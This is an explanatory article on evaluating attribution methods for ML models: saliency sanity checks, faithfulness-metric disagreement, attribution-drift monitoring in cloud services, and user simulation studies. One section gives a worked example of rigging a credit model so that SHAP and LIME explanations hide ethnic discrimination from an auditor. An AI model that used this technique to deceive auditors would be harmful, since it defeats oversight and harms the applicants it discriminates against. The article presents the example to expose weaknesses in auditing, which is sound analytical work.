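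Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change however many layers the researchers scrambled. This method produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative signals as it computes the gradient back through the network. The result for integrated gradients depended on the comparison. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative credits disappeared almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

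Guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. Even a random network will respond mostly to the digit, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network should look alike. They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

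Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with how the test measures change. Structural similarity, one of the usual measures, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so with variances of 1 and c = 0.01 the factor is only 0.005. A method that produces random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

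Scrambling from the output backwards also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on the lake, and a faithful map should leave it blank even after the layers above are scrambled. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a network with connections that skip layers, its outputs often stayed close to the original ones. These findings help explain the conflicting results that prompted their study. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients in the scrambling test, but substantially better on a deletion-style test that replaced image regions with blurred copies.

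*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conclusions sanity checks give for images do not carry over directly to text. It also finds that methods which multiply the gradient by the input copy the input's structure into the map, so the maps look similar whatever the model has learned. Developers can also adapt methods to pass sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modification that compares the gradients for every class instead of using only the gradient for the predicted class. Methods that had failed the checks passed with this change, but the paper describes only a possible improvement in the maps themselves.

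Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing, to remove noise. This made gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair scrambles every layer at once and measures the relative rise in the map's entropy:

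E = (H_after − H_before) / H_before

A faithful explanation should become more disordered when the model loses all its learned information, so E should be positive. This removes the need for a similarity measure but adds the assumption that disorder in the model shows up as disorder in the map.

Researchers still use the original test, and recent results confirm that the choice of similarity measure matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports one method whose maps before and after scrambling had similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but only around 0.5 on structural similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling for an explanation built into an image classifier. Yet the most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A developer who reported only the cosine similarity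 would have wrongly concluded that the explanation ignored the model.

The test can still expose a method that behaves like an edge detector on tasks where trained and untrained models should differ, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Where methods and scores disagree

Without known correct attributions to compare against, some researchers have checked a new attribution method by testing whether it ranks features in the same order as established ones. *Order in the Court* (2021) examined this practice for attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word of a text. In most cases, no two of the methods it compared agreed. The paper concludes that rank correlation between methods does not measure their quality.

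It seems that two correct attribution methods can disagree, since one may compare an applicant with an input of zeros and the other with the average applicant. Agreement isn't strong evidence that methods are correct, because two that fill in missing features with the same unrealistic values may make the same mistakes.

Computed scores also disagree about which attribution method is best. *M4*, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, applied five faithfulness scores to common attribution methods for image and text classifiers. The image tests used 5,000 photographs. These are the results for one image classifier, ResNet-50, with random numbers as a baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

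| Score | Random | GradCAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in output when top-ranked pixels go first (higher is better) | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Gap between removing bottom-ranked and top-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | 0.008 | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Similarity to the average explanation across several models (higher is better) | n/a | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
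| Infidelity (lower is better) | 3.015 | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| Match with a planted patch (higher is better) | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

GradCAM ranks first on three of the scores but last on the drop in output, where it barely beats a random ranking. Removing pixels in any order ruins a photograph fairly quickly, so even a random ranking causes a large drop. The gap score cancels much of this effect by subtracting one removal curve from the other. In the planted-patch test, the researchers trained the model to rely on a patch they had painted on the image, and all three methods found the patch almost perfectly.

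Li and colleagues also correlated the scores across models and methods. With infidelity reversed so that higher is better for every score, the gap, the similarity to other models' explanations and infidelity correlate with each other at between 0.44 and 0.59. The drop in output is almost unrelated to similarity (−0.01) and infidelity (0.06), and infidelity has a slight negative correlation with the planted patch score (−0.17). Liedeker and colleagues cite the benchmark as showing that faithfulness scores correlate only weakly with one another, which overstates the result for the first three of the five scores. Still, even at 0.59, one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in another.

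Some of the agreement may have little to do with faithfulness. Comparing an explanation with those of other models rewards it for being typical, so an explanation that reveals a fault unique to its model will lose points. Li and colleagues suspect that LIME did well on text partly because its calculation overlaps with the removal scores. No method was best for every model. On the average of all five scores, integrated gradients did well for two larger versions of ResNet but not for ResNet-50.

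Barr and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that scores also disagree on classification of tabular data, the kind of data credit models use. This leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. For images, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reports that different scores seem to measure different underlying concepts, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold for another.

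Later comparisons are broader. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks methods with 20 scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and includes three-dimensional data. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) criticizes earlier comparisons for neglecting consistent settings, and tests every combination of its methods, models and datasets under two orders of removal. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that explanations of larger image classifiers do not reliably overlap better with the object.

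Two scores can disagree without either being faulty. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that when deletion and insertion scores conflict, a safety auditor looking for the features a model cannot do without should prioritize deletion. A developer can choose between the scores only after deciding what the explanation is for, but a published ranking of methods by average score has already combined scores that measure different things.

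### Testing the scores

To test a score, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know, and bad explanations are easy to make. The random rankings in the benchmark above exposed a weakness in using the drop in output as a score, and the noise maps exposed one in using structural similarity.

Good tests are harder to build, because someone has to know how the model works. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose inner workings are known, each paired with synthetic data, so researchers can test attribution methods on one kind of model behaviour at a time, as programmers test a single function. Its tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method. Two banks that report using the same method may therefore have run different calculations.

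Knowing exactly how a model works doesn't always determine which attribution is right. Suppose sensor a measures a signal plus some interference, and sensor b measures only the interference. The best model for predicting the signal is f = a − b. On its own, b contains no information about the signal, but the model depends on it as much as on a. An attribution that gives b a large credit is faithful to the model, but it will mislead a reader who takes the credit to mean that b is related to the signal. A benchmark therefore needs to define whether credit should reflect the model's dependence on an input or the input's relation to the signal before it can be used to mark an attribution wrong.

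Most scores have had little testing of this kind. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that few scores came with any analysis of their sensitivity or stability, and that validation outside the original setting was rare. Different papers also use the same name for different calculations. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new score come with a standard card listing its assumptions, its known failures and the ways a method could score well without being any better. Such a card would make results easier to compare, but whoever writes it would still have to discover the failures first.

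### A biased model with an innocent explanation

A developer may also want to hide something. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as well documented that an adversary can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction. A bank's auditor could therefore see harmless-looking explanations from a model that discriminates.

Suppose an application form has two yes-or-no fields. Field g records whether the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority, and field h records whether they changed their phone number in the past year. For real applications, the model's risk score is 0.9g, so it depends entirely on ethnicity. The developer knows that the auditor's software switches a field off by replacing it with its average, which is 0.3 for g and 0.4 for h. No real form contains fractions, so the developer adds a second rule that outputs 0.9h if either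 field contains one. The auditor then explains the score of an applicant with a 1 in both fields.

| Input | g | h | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real application | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| g switched off | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| h switched off | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Both switched off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Shapley credits computed from these outputs are 0 for ethnicity and 0.54 for the phone number, and a LIME surrogate would give the same result. This explanation does well on the computed scores. It is complete, because the credits add up to the difference between 0.9 and 0.36, and its faithfulness correlation is 1. On the deletion test, removing the phone number first gives an area of 0.99, which is better than the 1.53 from removing ethnicity first. The scores fail because they are computed with the same artificial inputs as the explanation, so they test only the innocent rule. But if the auditor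 changes g from 1 to 0 on the form and resubmits it, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.

A real cheat would be less crude and might use a classifier trained to distinguish altered inputs from genuine ones. An auditor can make altered inputs harder to detect by filling gaps with values from real applications, though combining fields from different people still produces some unrealistic applications. Access to the code would help the auditor more than this way of filling gaps.

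This example proves that someone can game these scores, but not that they are useless for a model nobody has rigged. None of these proofs and experiments involved people reading the explanations. A score that correlates poorly with every other faithfulness score might still be high for the explanations that help a loan officer catch a mistake, and one that measures faithfulness perfectly might be high for explanations the officer cannot follow.

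## Experiments with explanations as monitors of deployed models

Outcomes such as loan defaults can take years to appear, so some operators track which features a model relies on, hoping that a change in this reliance will help them detect falling accuracy sooner.

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a case at Google. In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, an engineer working on content recommendations, received an alert that one feature had suddenly become less important to a model. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team generated the feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases. After Gruia retrained the model, two other features made up for the lost one and accuracy recovered.

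Attributions, unlike measures of input drift, are in the same units as the model's output, so a bank can compare the effect of a change in income with that of a change in postcode. They can also change when two features start to occur together more often, even if neither feature has changed on its own.

Attributions show only what the model uses, which may not be everything that matters. In one of Taly and Sato's examples, the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The second input is always 0 in the training data, so a model that copies the first input is always right. After deployment, the second input is always 1, and the model is always wrong. The attributions don't change, because the model ignores the second input and the distribution of the first is unchanged. A monitor that compared inputs would detect the shift immediately. Attributions can also cause false alarms,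 since an important input may shift without making the model less accurate. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

### Comparing feature rankings

Amazon launched SageMaker Model Monitor, a cloud service for checking deployed models, in 2019 and added attribution drift a year later. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, explain the method. The service computes SHAP attributions for the training data and for a batch of live cases, and ranks the features by their overall attribution in each. It then compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score best known from grading search results:

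DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (the same sum for the training order)

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f) is that feature's attribution in the training data. The logarithm gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged.

Suppose the training attributions are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for age and 0.2 for debt, and the live order is debt, income, age.

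- Live order: 0.2/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.665
- Training order: 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789
- NDCG: 0.665 / 0.789 = 0.84

The service raises an alert below 0.9, so this change would trigger one. The table shows every possible live order for the same model.

| Live order | NDCG | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| income, age, debt | 1.00 | no |
| income, debt, age | 0.98 | no |
| age, income, debt | 0.91 | no |
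| age, debt, income | 0.86 | yes |
| debt, income, age | 0.84 | yes |
| debt, age, income | 0.81 | yes |

Age can replace income as the top-ranked feature without triggering an alert. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the live attributions. If income's attribution fell from 0.5 to 0.31 and the others stayed the same, the score would still be 1 because the order would not change. But live attributions of 0.35 for debt, 0.33 for income and 0.32 for age would trigger an alert, even though the three are nearly equal.

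The threshold is also stricter for some models than for others. If the training attributions were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, even a complete reversal of the features' order would score 0.97, so no reordering could cause an alert. Nigenda and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.9.

The threshold has not changed since. In an example from AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the three features of a college admissions model reverse their order, giving a score of 0.69. When the score falls below 0.9, the service logs a violation, but according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the entry does not show which feature's attribution changed. Taly and Sato describe a method that compares each feature's average absolute attribution with its earlier value. This would show that income's attribution fell from 0.5 to 0.31 and identify income as the feature to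 investigate.

### What cloud platforms offer in late 2026

Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source tools and says they cover attribution drift, but its replacement steps deal only with data quality, accuracy and bias. For input drift, one sample system raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. Amazon also closed Clarify, the companion service that computes the SHAP values. AWS's *Clarify availability change* suggests running SHAP on a schedule but does not specify a drift score or a threshold, so new customers have to choose their own.

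Google is making a similar change. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* requires customers to use Vertex Explainable AI, which the company deprecated in March 2026 and will shut down in March 2027. Google recommends the open-source versions of SHAP and LIME instead. Attribution monitoring in its current form will presumably end too, although Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* still lists an Explainable AI service among those that users of the new monitoring system pay for.

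In 2025 Microsoft offered monitoring for attribution drift in tabular models, using the same NDCG score as Amazon. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* labels this monitoring a preview feature and advises against using preview features in production.

Neither Amazon nor Google has said that attribution alerts worked badly, so the closures tell us little about whether they did.

### Telling training attributions from live ones

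A ranking reduces thousands of explanations to a single list, which can hide a lot. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, instead compares the full sets of explanations. A difference between the explanations of training cases and those of live cases is called explanation shift. To detect it, an engineer trains a second model, a classifier, to tell the two sets apart:

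1. Compute attributions for cases from the training period and label them "old".
2. Compute attributions for live cases and label them "new".
3. Train the classifier on some of these attributions and test it on the rest.

The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen new case as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the classifier separates the two sets perfectly.

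For example, suppose a credit model predicts a risk of 0.8 for applicants who have both a recent missed payment and a short time in their job, and 0 for everyone else. In the training data, each problem affects half of the applicants, and the two occur independently. Among live applicants, each problem still affects half, but the two always occur together.

| Missed payment | Short job tenure | SHAP credits | Share of training cases | Share of live cases |
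| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.3 and 0.3 | 25% | 50% |
| yes | no | 0.1 and −0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| no | yes | −0.3 and 0.1 | 25% | 0% |
| no | no | −0.1 and −0.1 | 25% | 50% |

A monitor that checks one feature at a time detects no change, because each feature is still "yes" for half of the applicants. Ranking the features by average absolute credit also misses the change, since the average is 0.2 for both features before and after. But the classifier can learn that credits of 0.1 and −0.3 no longer occur together, and achieves an AUC of 0.75.

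Other monitors would also catch this shift. The average predicted risk doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which anyone watching the outputs would notice. A classifier trained on the two input fields together would do just as well as one trained on the attributions. In general, if a fixed procedure computes the attributions from the inputs, they cannot contain any information about the shift that the inputs lack, so with unlimited data an ideal classifier would do at least as well using the inputs.

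Attributions have the advantage of leaving out input changes that barely affect the model's output. Suppose the application form records the customer's type of phone, which has almost no effect on the credit score. After a new phone comes out, a classifier trained on the inputs could easily tell old applications from new ones and would raise a needless alarm, while the attributions would hardly change.

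Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the output. If missed payments become rarer and short job tenures become more common, the distribution of scores may stay the same while the reasons for them change.

Mougan Navarro tested the detector on synthetic and real data, including US census surveys, and found it more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than methods based on shifts in the data. But a model's behaviour can change without the model becoming less accurate. If more applicants have missed payments, a good model should give more of them high scores for that reason. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that it remains unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of accuracy.

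### Estimating the loss and dividing it among features

Decker and colleagues instead try to estimate how much accuracy a model has lost because of a shift and which features were responsible. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, starts by pairing each live case with its likely version before the shift. It finds these pairs with optimal transport, a technique for turning one set of data into another with the least total change, usually measured by the squared distance between paired cases.

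Suppose a model predicts pump failures. Two pumps in the old data have temperatures of 50°C and 60°C, and two live readings are 80°C and 90°C. Pairing 50 with 80 and 60 with 90 gives a sum of squared differences of 30² + 30² = 1,800. The other pairing gives 40² + 20² = 2,000. The pairing with the smaller sum implies that both readings have risen by 30 degrees. With more data, the method may split a live case among several possible earlier versions.

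The next step is to create cases in which only some features have shifted. For example, suppose an old case comes from a pump that did not fail, with a temperature of 60°C and a vibration of 2 mm/s. Its live partner has readings of 90°C and 3 mm/s. Nobody knows yet whether the live pump will fail, but the old outcome can stand in for the missing one if the shift did not affect the outcome. Since the old outcome is "no failure", the model's error is the failure risk it predicts.

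| What has shifted | Temperature | Vibration | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 60°C | 2 mm/s | 0.1 |
| temperature | 90°C | 2 mm/s | 0.7 |
| vibration | 60°C | 3 mm/s | 0.2 |
| both | 90°C | 3 mm/s | 0.9 |

The Shapley rule then divides the increase of 0.8 between the two features. Temperature adds 0.6 if it shifts first and 0.7 if it shifts second, so it gets the average, 0.65, and vibration gets the remaining 0.15.

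This is more informative than detecting that an important feature has drifted. If the model only checked whether the temperature was above 50°C, a rise from 60°C to 90°C would cause no harm, and the method would correctly attribute none to temperature.

An engineer who saw this result would check the thermometer first and replace it if it read 30 degrees too high. Decker and colleagues consider retraining ineffective when a sensor is defective, but it may be unavoidable, in their view, when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. The Google incident was a partial exception, in which retraining fixed the effects of a data fault because other features could replace the missing one.

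Suppose instead that the relationship has changed, because worn seals make pumps fail more often at the same temperature and vibration as before. The live cases still closely match the old ones, so the method estimates almost no loss. If many more pumps than expected go on to fail, the engineer can infer that no shift in the recorded features caused the errors and that the model probably needs retraining, but only once the labels arrive.

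The method also can't distinguish a broken thermometer from pumps that are running hotter, because the readings are the same in both cases. If the pumps are hotter, the old outcome may be a poor substitute for the new one, and the method would count the model's higher risk estimate as an error even if it were right. The calculation can direct the engineer to temperature, but someone still has to inspect the thermometer.

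The pairing also assumes that the shift changed existing kinds of cases and not just how common they are. Suppose half of the pumps in the old data ran hot and half ran cool, and now 90% run hot. The method has to use all of the old cases equally, so it pairs many of the new hot pumps with old cool ones and treats them as pumps that have heated up.

Decker and colleagues tested the method on images, audio and tabular data, with simulated data faults, hardware degradation and selection bias. They report that it outperformed several simpler methods on measures they devised for the purpose.

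### Why accuracy without labels depends on assumptions

Suppose a bank's model approves 100 applicants because it predicts they will repay. In a stable economy 90 of them repay, but in a recession only 60 do. If the recession begins after the bank approves the loans, the application forms, scores and attributions are identical in both cases. Any monitor that uses only this information must give the same estimate of accuracy for both. An estimate of 75% would be wrong by 15 percentage points either way, and any other estimate would be worse in at least one case.

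A better drift score cannot solve this problem, because the data lack the necessary information. Decker and colleagues cite several proofs that performance cannot be estimated without labels if the shift can take any form. Estimating it without labels requires assumptions about the shift or the model.

One common assumption is covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. Engineers can then reweight old cases with known outcomes to match the live mix. Suppose a model is right about 90% of homeowners and 60% of tenants. If tenants rise from 20% to 50% of applicants, its estimated accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. This estimate will be wrong if a rent increase makes tenants more likely to default.

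A second approach assumes label shift, which means that the proportion of defaulters may change, but defaulters as a group still have the same characteristics, and so do people who repay.

A third approach estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy. But calibration often fails after a shift in the data, which is when an operator most needs the estimate.

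An operator can sometimes avoid these assumptions by paying for labels. If investigators check 200 randomly chosen card payments and find that the model was right on about 80% of them, that estimate should usually be within six percentage points of the true accuracy. This does not work for a loan that is not due until next year, because no one yet knows whether it will be repaid.

### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

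Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether attributions would reveal drift that the researchers had introduced themselves. The study, from September 2026, used four public datasets and a synthetic one:

- COMPAS, with 7,214 records used to predict reoffending
- German Credit, with 1,000 records
- Communities & Crime, with 2,215 records
- the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, with 16,789 records
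- synthetic data, with 25,000 records

They trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model (XGBoost) on each dataset. They then altered the test data in two ways, without retraining the models. In one, they added Gaussian noise (random error that follows a bell curve). In the other, they multiplied each feature by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5, then moved the values up or down by an amount chosen to reduce performance substantially. For the expenditure survey, they also tested a natural shift by training on data from 2017 to 2019 and testing on 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic.

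To see whether the explanations changed, they used TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and ranked the features by average absolute attribution before and after each shift. The table shows selected results. AUC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Data | Shift | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top-five positions unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
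| Synthetic | Gaussian noise | random forest | 94.71% | 84.55% | 5 of 5 |
| Synthetic | Gaussian noise | XGBoost | 95.95% | 83.97% | 4 of 5 |
| Expenditure survey | rescaling | XGBoost | 85.43% | 79.47% | 5 of 5 |
| Communities & Crime | rescaling | random forest | 90.16% | 81.09% | 1 of 5 |
| Expenditure survey | Gaussian noise | random forest | 87.00% | 86.99% | 5 of 5 |
| Expenditure survey | Covid pandemic | random forest | 85.90% | 84.54% | 5 of 5 |
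| Expenditure survey | Covid pandemic | XGBoost | 85.55% | 82.90% | 2 of 5 |

The explanations failed most clearly as a monitor for the random forest on synthetic data, which lost about ten points of AUC while its top five features stayed in the same order. The XGBoost model lost six points on the rescaled expenditure survey, again without any change in the top five. For Communities & Crime, however, the attributions changed along with the performance.

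On the noisy expenditure data, the random forest's AUC fell by only 0.01 points and its ranking stayed stable. Zafar and colleagues also count this stable ranking as a failure to detect drift, but an operator who wants to know about falling accuracy would not want an alert here.

Averaging is part of the reason a feature ranking can stay the same while accuracy collapses. Suppose a low income adds 0.2 to an applicant's risk and a high income subtracts 0.2. A database error then gives each applicant somebody else's income. The predictions become much worse, but the average absolute attribution for income is still 0.2, so income keeps its place in the ranking. The overall distribution of incomes doesn't change either. A classifier that used all the features together might still detect that people's incomes no longer fit their debts.

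The results depend heavily on injected noise. Real faults are more likely to affect a few features, for example when a supplier changes the units of one field or stops filling in another. Adding noise to every numerical feature is a reasonable way to control the size of a shift, but it does not show how often attribution monitoring would miss a real fault. The Covid comparison is more realistic, and its results were mixed.

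### False positives in the COMPAS data

In a separate experiment, Zafar and colleagues shifted the age and race features in the COMPAS data and measured the random forest's errors for a protected group and a privileged one. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

| | Protected group | Privileged group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate before | 37.84% | 10.17% |
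| False positive rate after | 70.39% | 36.17% |
| Accuracy before | 63.93% | 67.98% |
| Accuracy after | 59.78% | 63.63% |

False positive rates rose sharply in both groups, and the gap between them grew from about 28 to 34 percentage points. The privileged group's rate rose more proportionally, more than tripling while the protected group's rate less than doubled. A milder version of the shift raised the rates to 44.50% for the protected group and 13.23% for the privileged group, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each.

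TreeSHAP did not reveal the problem, because age was outside the five most important features both before and after the shift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP rankings would wrongly approve the model.

A much simpler check, counting the model's predictions for each group, would probably have caught the larger shift without any labels or explanations. Accuracy fell by only about four points even though false positives rose steeply, so the model must also have identified more of the people who did reoffend. If half of the protected group did not reoffend, the share of the group that the model flagged would have risen by about 28 percentage points.

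Mougan Navarro proposes another check that needs no labels, which tests whether a classifier can identify a person's social group from the model's attributions. This can show that a model treats groups differently, but not that it makes more mistakes about one of them.

Zafar and colleagues propose a monitoring system that combines TreeSHAP with three other signals. A classifier checks for changes in the inputs, a second method estimates performance from the model's confidence, and a decision tree imitates the model so that engineers can see whether the tree's main features change. The system raises an alert if any signal crosses its threshold.

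The system raised an alert in all 22 main experiments. In one, on German Credit data, the random forest's AUC was 75.70% both before and after the noise. The researchers did not run the system on data without a shift, so an alarm that was always on would have done equally well. They acknowledge that the system may produce false alarms and cause alert fatigue, where people start to ignore warnings because there are too many.

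The decision tree may be a major source of false alarms. Noise in the expenditure survey barely affected the random forest's AUC, but only two of the tree's top five features stayed the same. Small changes in data can produce a very different tree, so a change in its top features does not necessarily mean that anything important has changed.

### Whether the alarms helped operators

None of these studies tested whether an attribution alert helped anyone find or fix a fault. Nigenda and colleagues interviewed customers about setting up the Amazon service but did not report what customers did after an attribution alert. In their retraining experiment, which used a simulated model and no attributions, retraining when the error became too high gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than retraining on a fixed schedule, but measuring the error requires labels.

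They did test how often alerts about bias were correct. With samples of about 200 cases, the system was right more than 80% of the time when the bias was within the acceptable range. The service analyses data every hour, so a false alarm rate just under 20% would mean almost five false alarms a day.

The incident Taly and Sato describe is the only one here in which an operator received an attribution alert and acted on it. It shows that such an alert can help, but it is a single success reported by a company promoting its own monitoring product. The engineer might have fixed the problem just as quickly without attributions. The faulty feature had lost much of its data, so a simple count of missing values would probably have triggered an alert too.

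A proper test would give engineers a series of simulated faults, mixed with periods when nothing was wrong. Some engineers would get attribution alerts as well as ordinary monitoring of inputs and outputs, and others would get only the ordinary monitoring. Researchers could compare how quickly each group found the faults, whether it chose the right repair, and how often it retrained a model that was working correctly.

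## Experiments in which people predict a model from its explanations

Someone who understands a model should be able to say, at least roughly, what it will do with a case they have not seen. Forward simulation tests this by asking people to predict a model's outputs after learning from its explanations. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

### How forward simulation works

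Suppose a bank wants to know whether SHAP explanations help its loan officers understand a credit model. In the training phase, the officers look through fifteen past applications, each with the model's decision and an explanation of it. In the test phase, they get new applications without the model's decisions and predict them.

If the officers predict 75% of the model's decisions correctly, the explanations may not have helped. The officers know about lending, and they could have learned to predict the model from the fifteen decisions alone. The bank therefore needs a baseline group that gets the same training without explanations. It also needs a control group that gets uninformative explanations, such as highlights produced without using the model, because any highlighting might make people pay more attention.

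Prior knowledge can also distort the scores. If the model is right on 90% of applications, an officer who ignores the model and gives the right answer will match it 90% of the time. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing cases so that the model is wrong on half of them.

Some experiments let people see explanations during the test, while others hide them. A visible explanation may reveal the model's answer. For example, an explanation colored red for every refusal would let people predict perfectly without learning how the model works. Hiding the explanations removes this risk but makes the test less like real use, since a loan officer at work would normally have the explanation on the screen.

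Some researchers use fewer participants by testing each one twice, first without explanations and then with them, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Some of the improvement may then come from practice. Others replace the participants with language models, which is cheaper still, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can make predictions without using the explanations.

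In a related test called counterfactual simulation, people see a case with the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term this way, but *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses it for a task in which people change one attribute themselves to get a different output.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

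Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. They used three scenarios:

- Huskies and wolves. The model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A good explanation should reveal this bias.
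- Leaves. The model told apart leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot distinguish by shape. It seemed to rely on fine details such as the veins and the edge of the leaf, which a good explanation should point out.
- Foxes. The model was a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A good explanation should help people see why.

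Each person took part in one scenario and saw one kind of explanation, or none. The control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye in a picture, which do not depend on the model. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the five training images, so that a poor memory would not count against an explanation. For the huskies and foxes, the model was wrong about half of the images.

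Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people trained with explanations by that of people trained without them:

Utility-K = P(match with the model, after K examples with explanations) / P(match with the model, after K examples without explanations)

On the husky and wolf images, people trained with GradCAM correctly predicted the model's output for 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the test images in the three rounds. People without explanations did so for 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, here about equal to their average, 1.34. The table gives the score for every method and marks statistically significant gains over the baseline with an asterisk. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much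 the output changes.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

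The control scores suggest that the gains did not come from extra attention alone. Colin and colleagues take the drops below 1 as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the drops are small and the leaf control score was slightly above 1.

Scores from different scenarios are not directly comparable because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement. People without explanations correctly predicted the model's output for about 75% of the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33.

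The best method depended on the visual feature the model was using. GradCAM produces large, smooth blobs, which suit a patch of snow but are too coarse for the veins of a leaf. The plain gradient picks out fine detail but tends to break up a patch of snow into scattered dots. The gradient was one of the two least useful methods for the huskies and one of the two best for the leaves.

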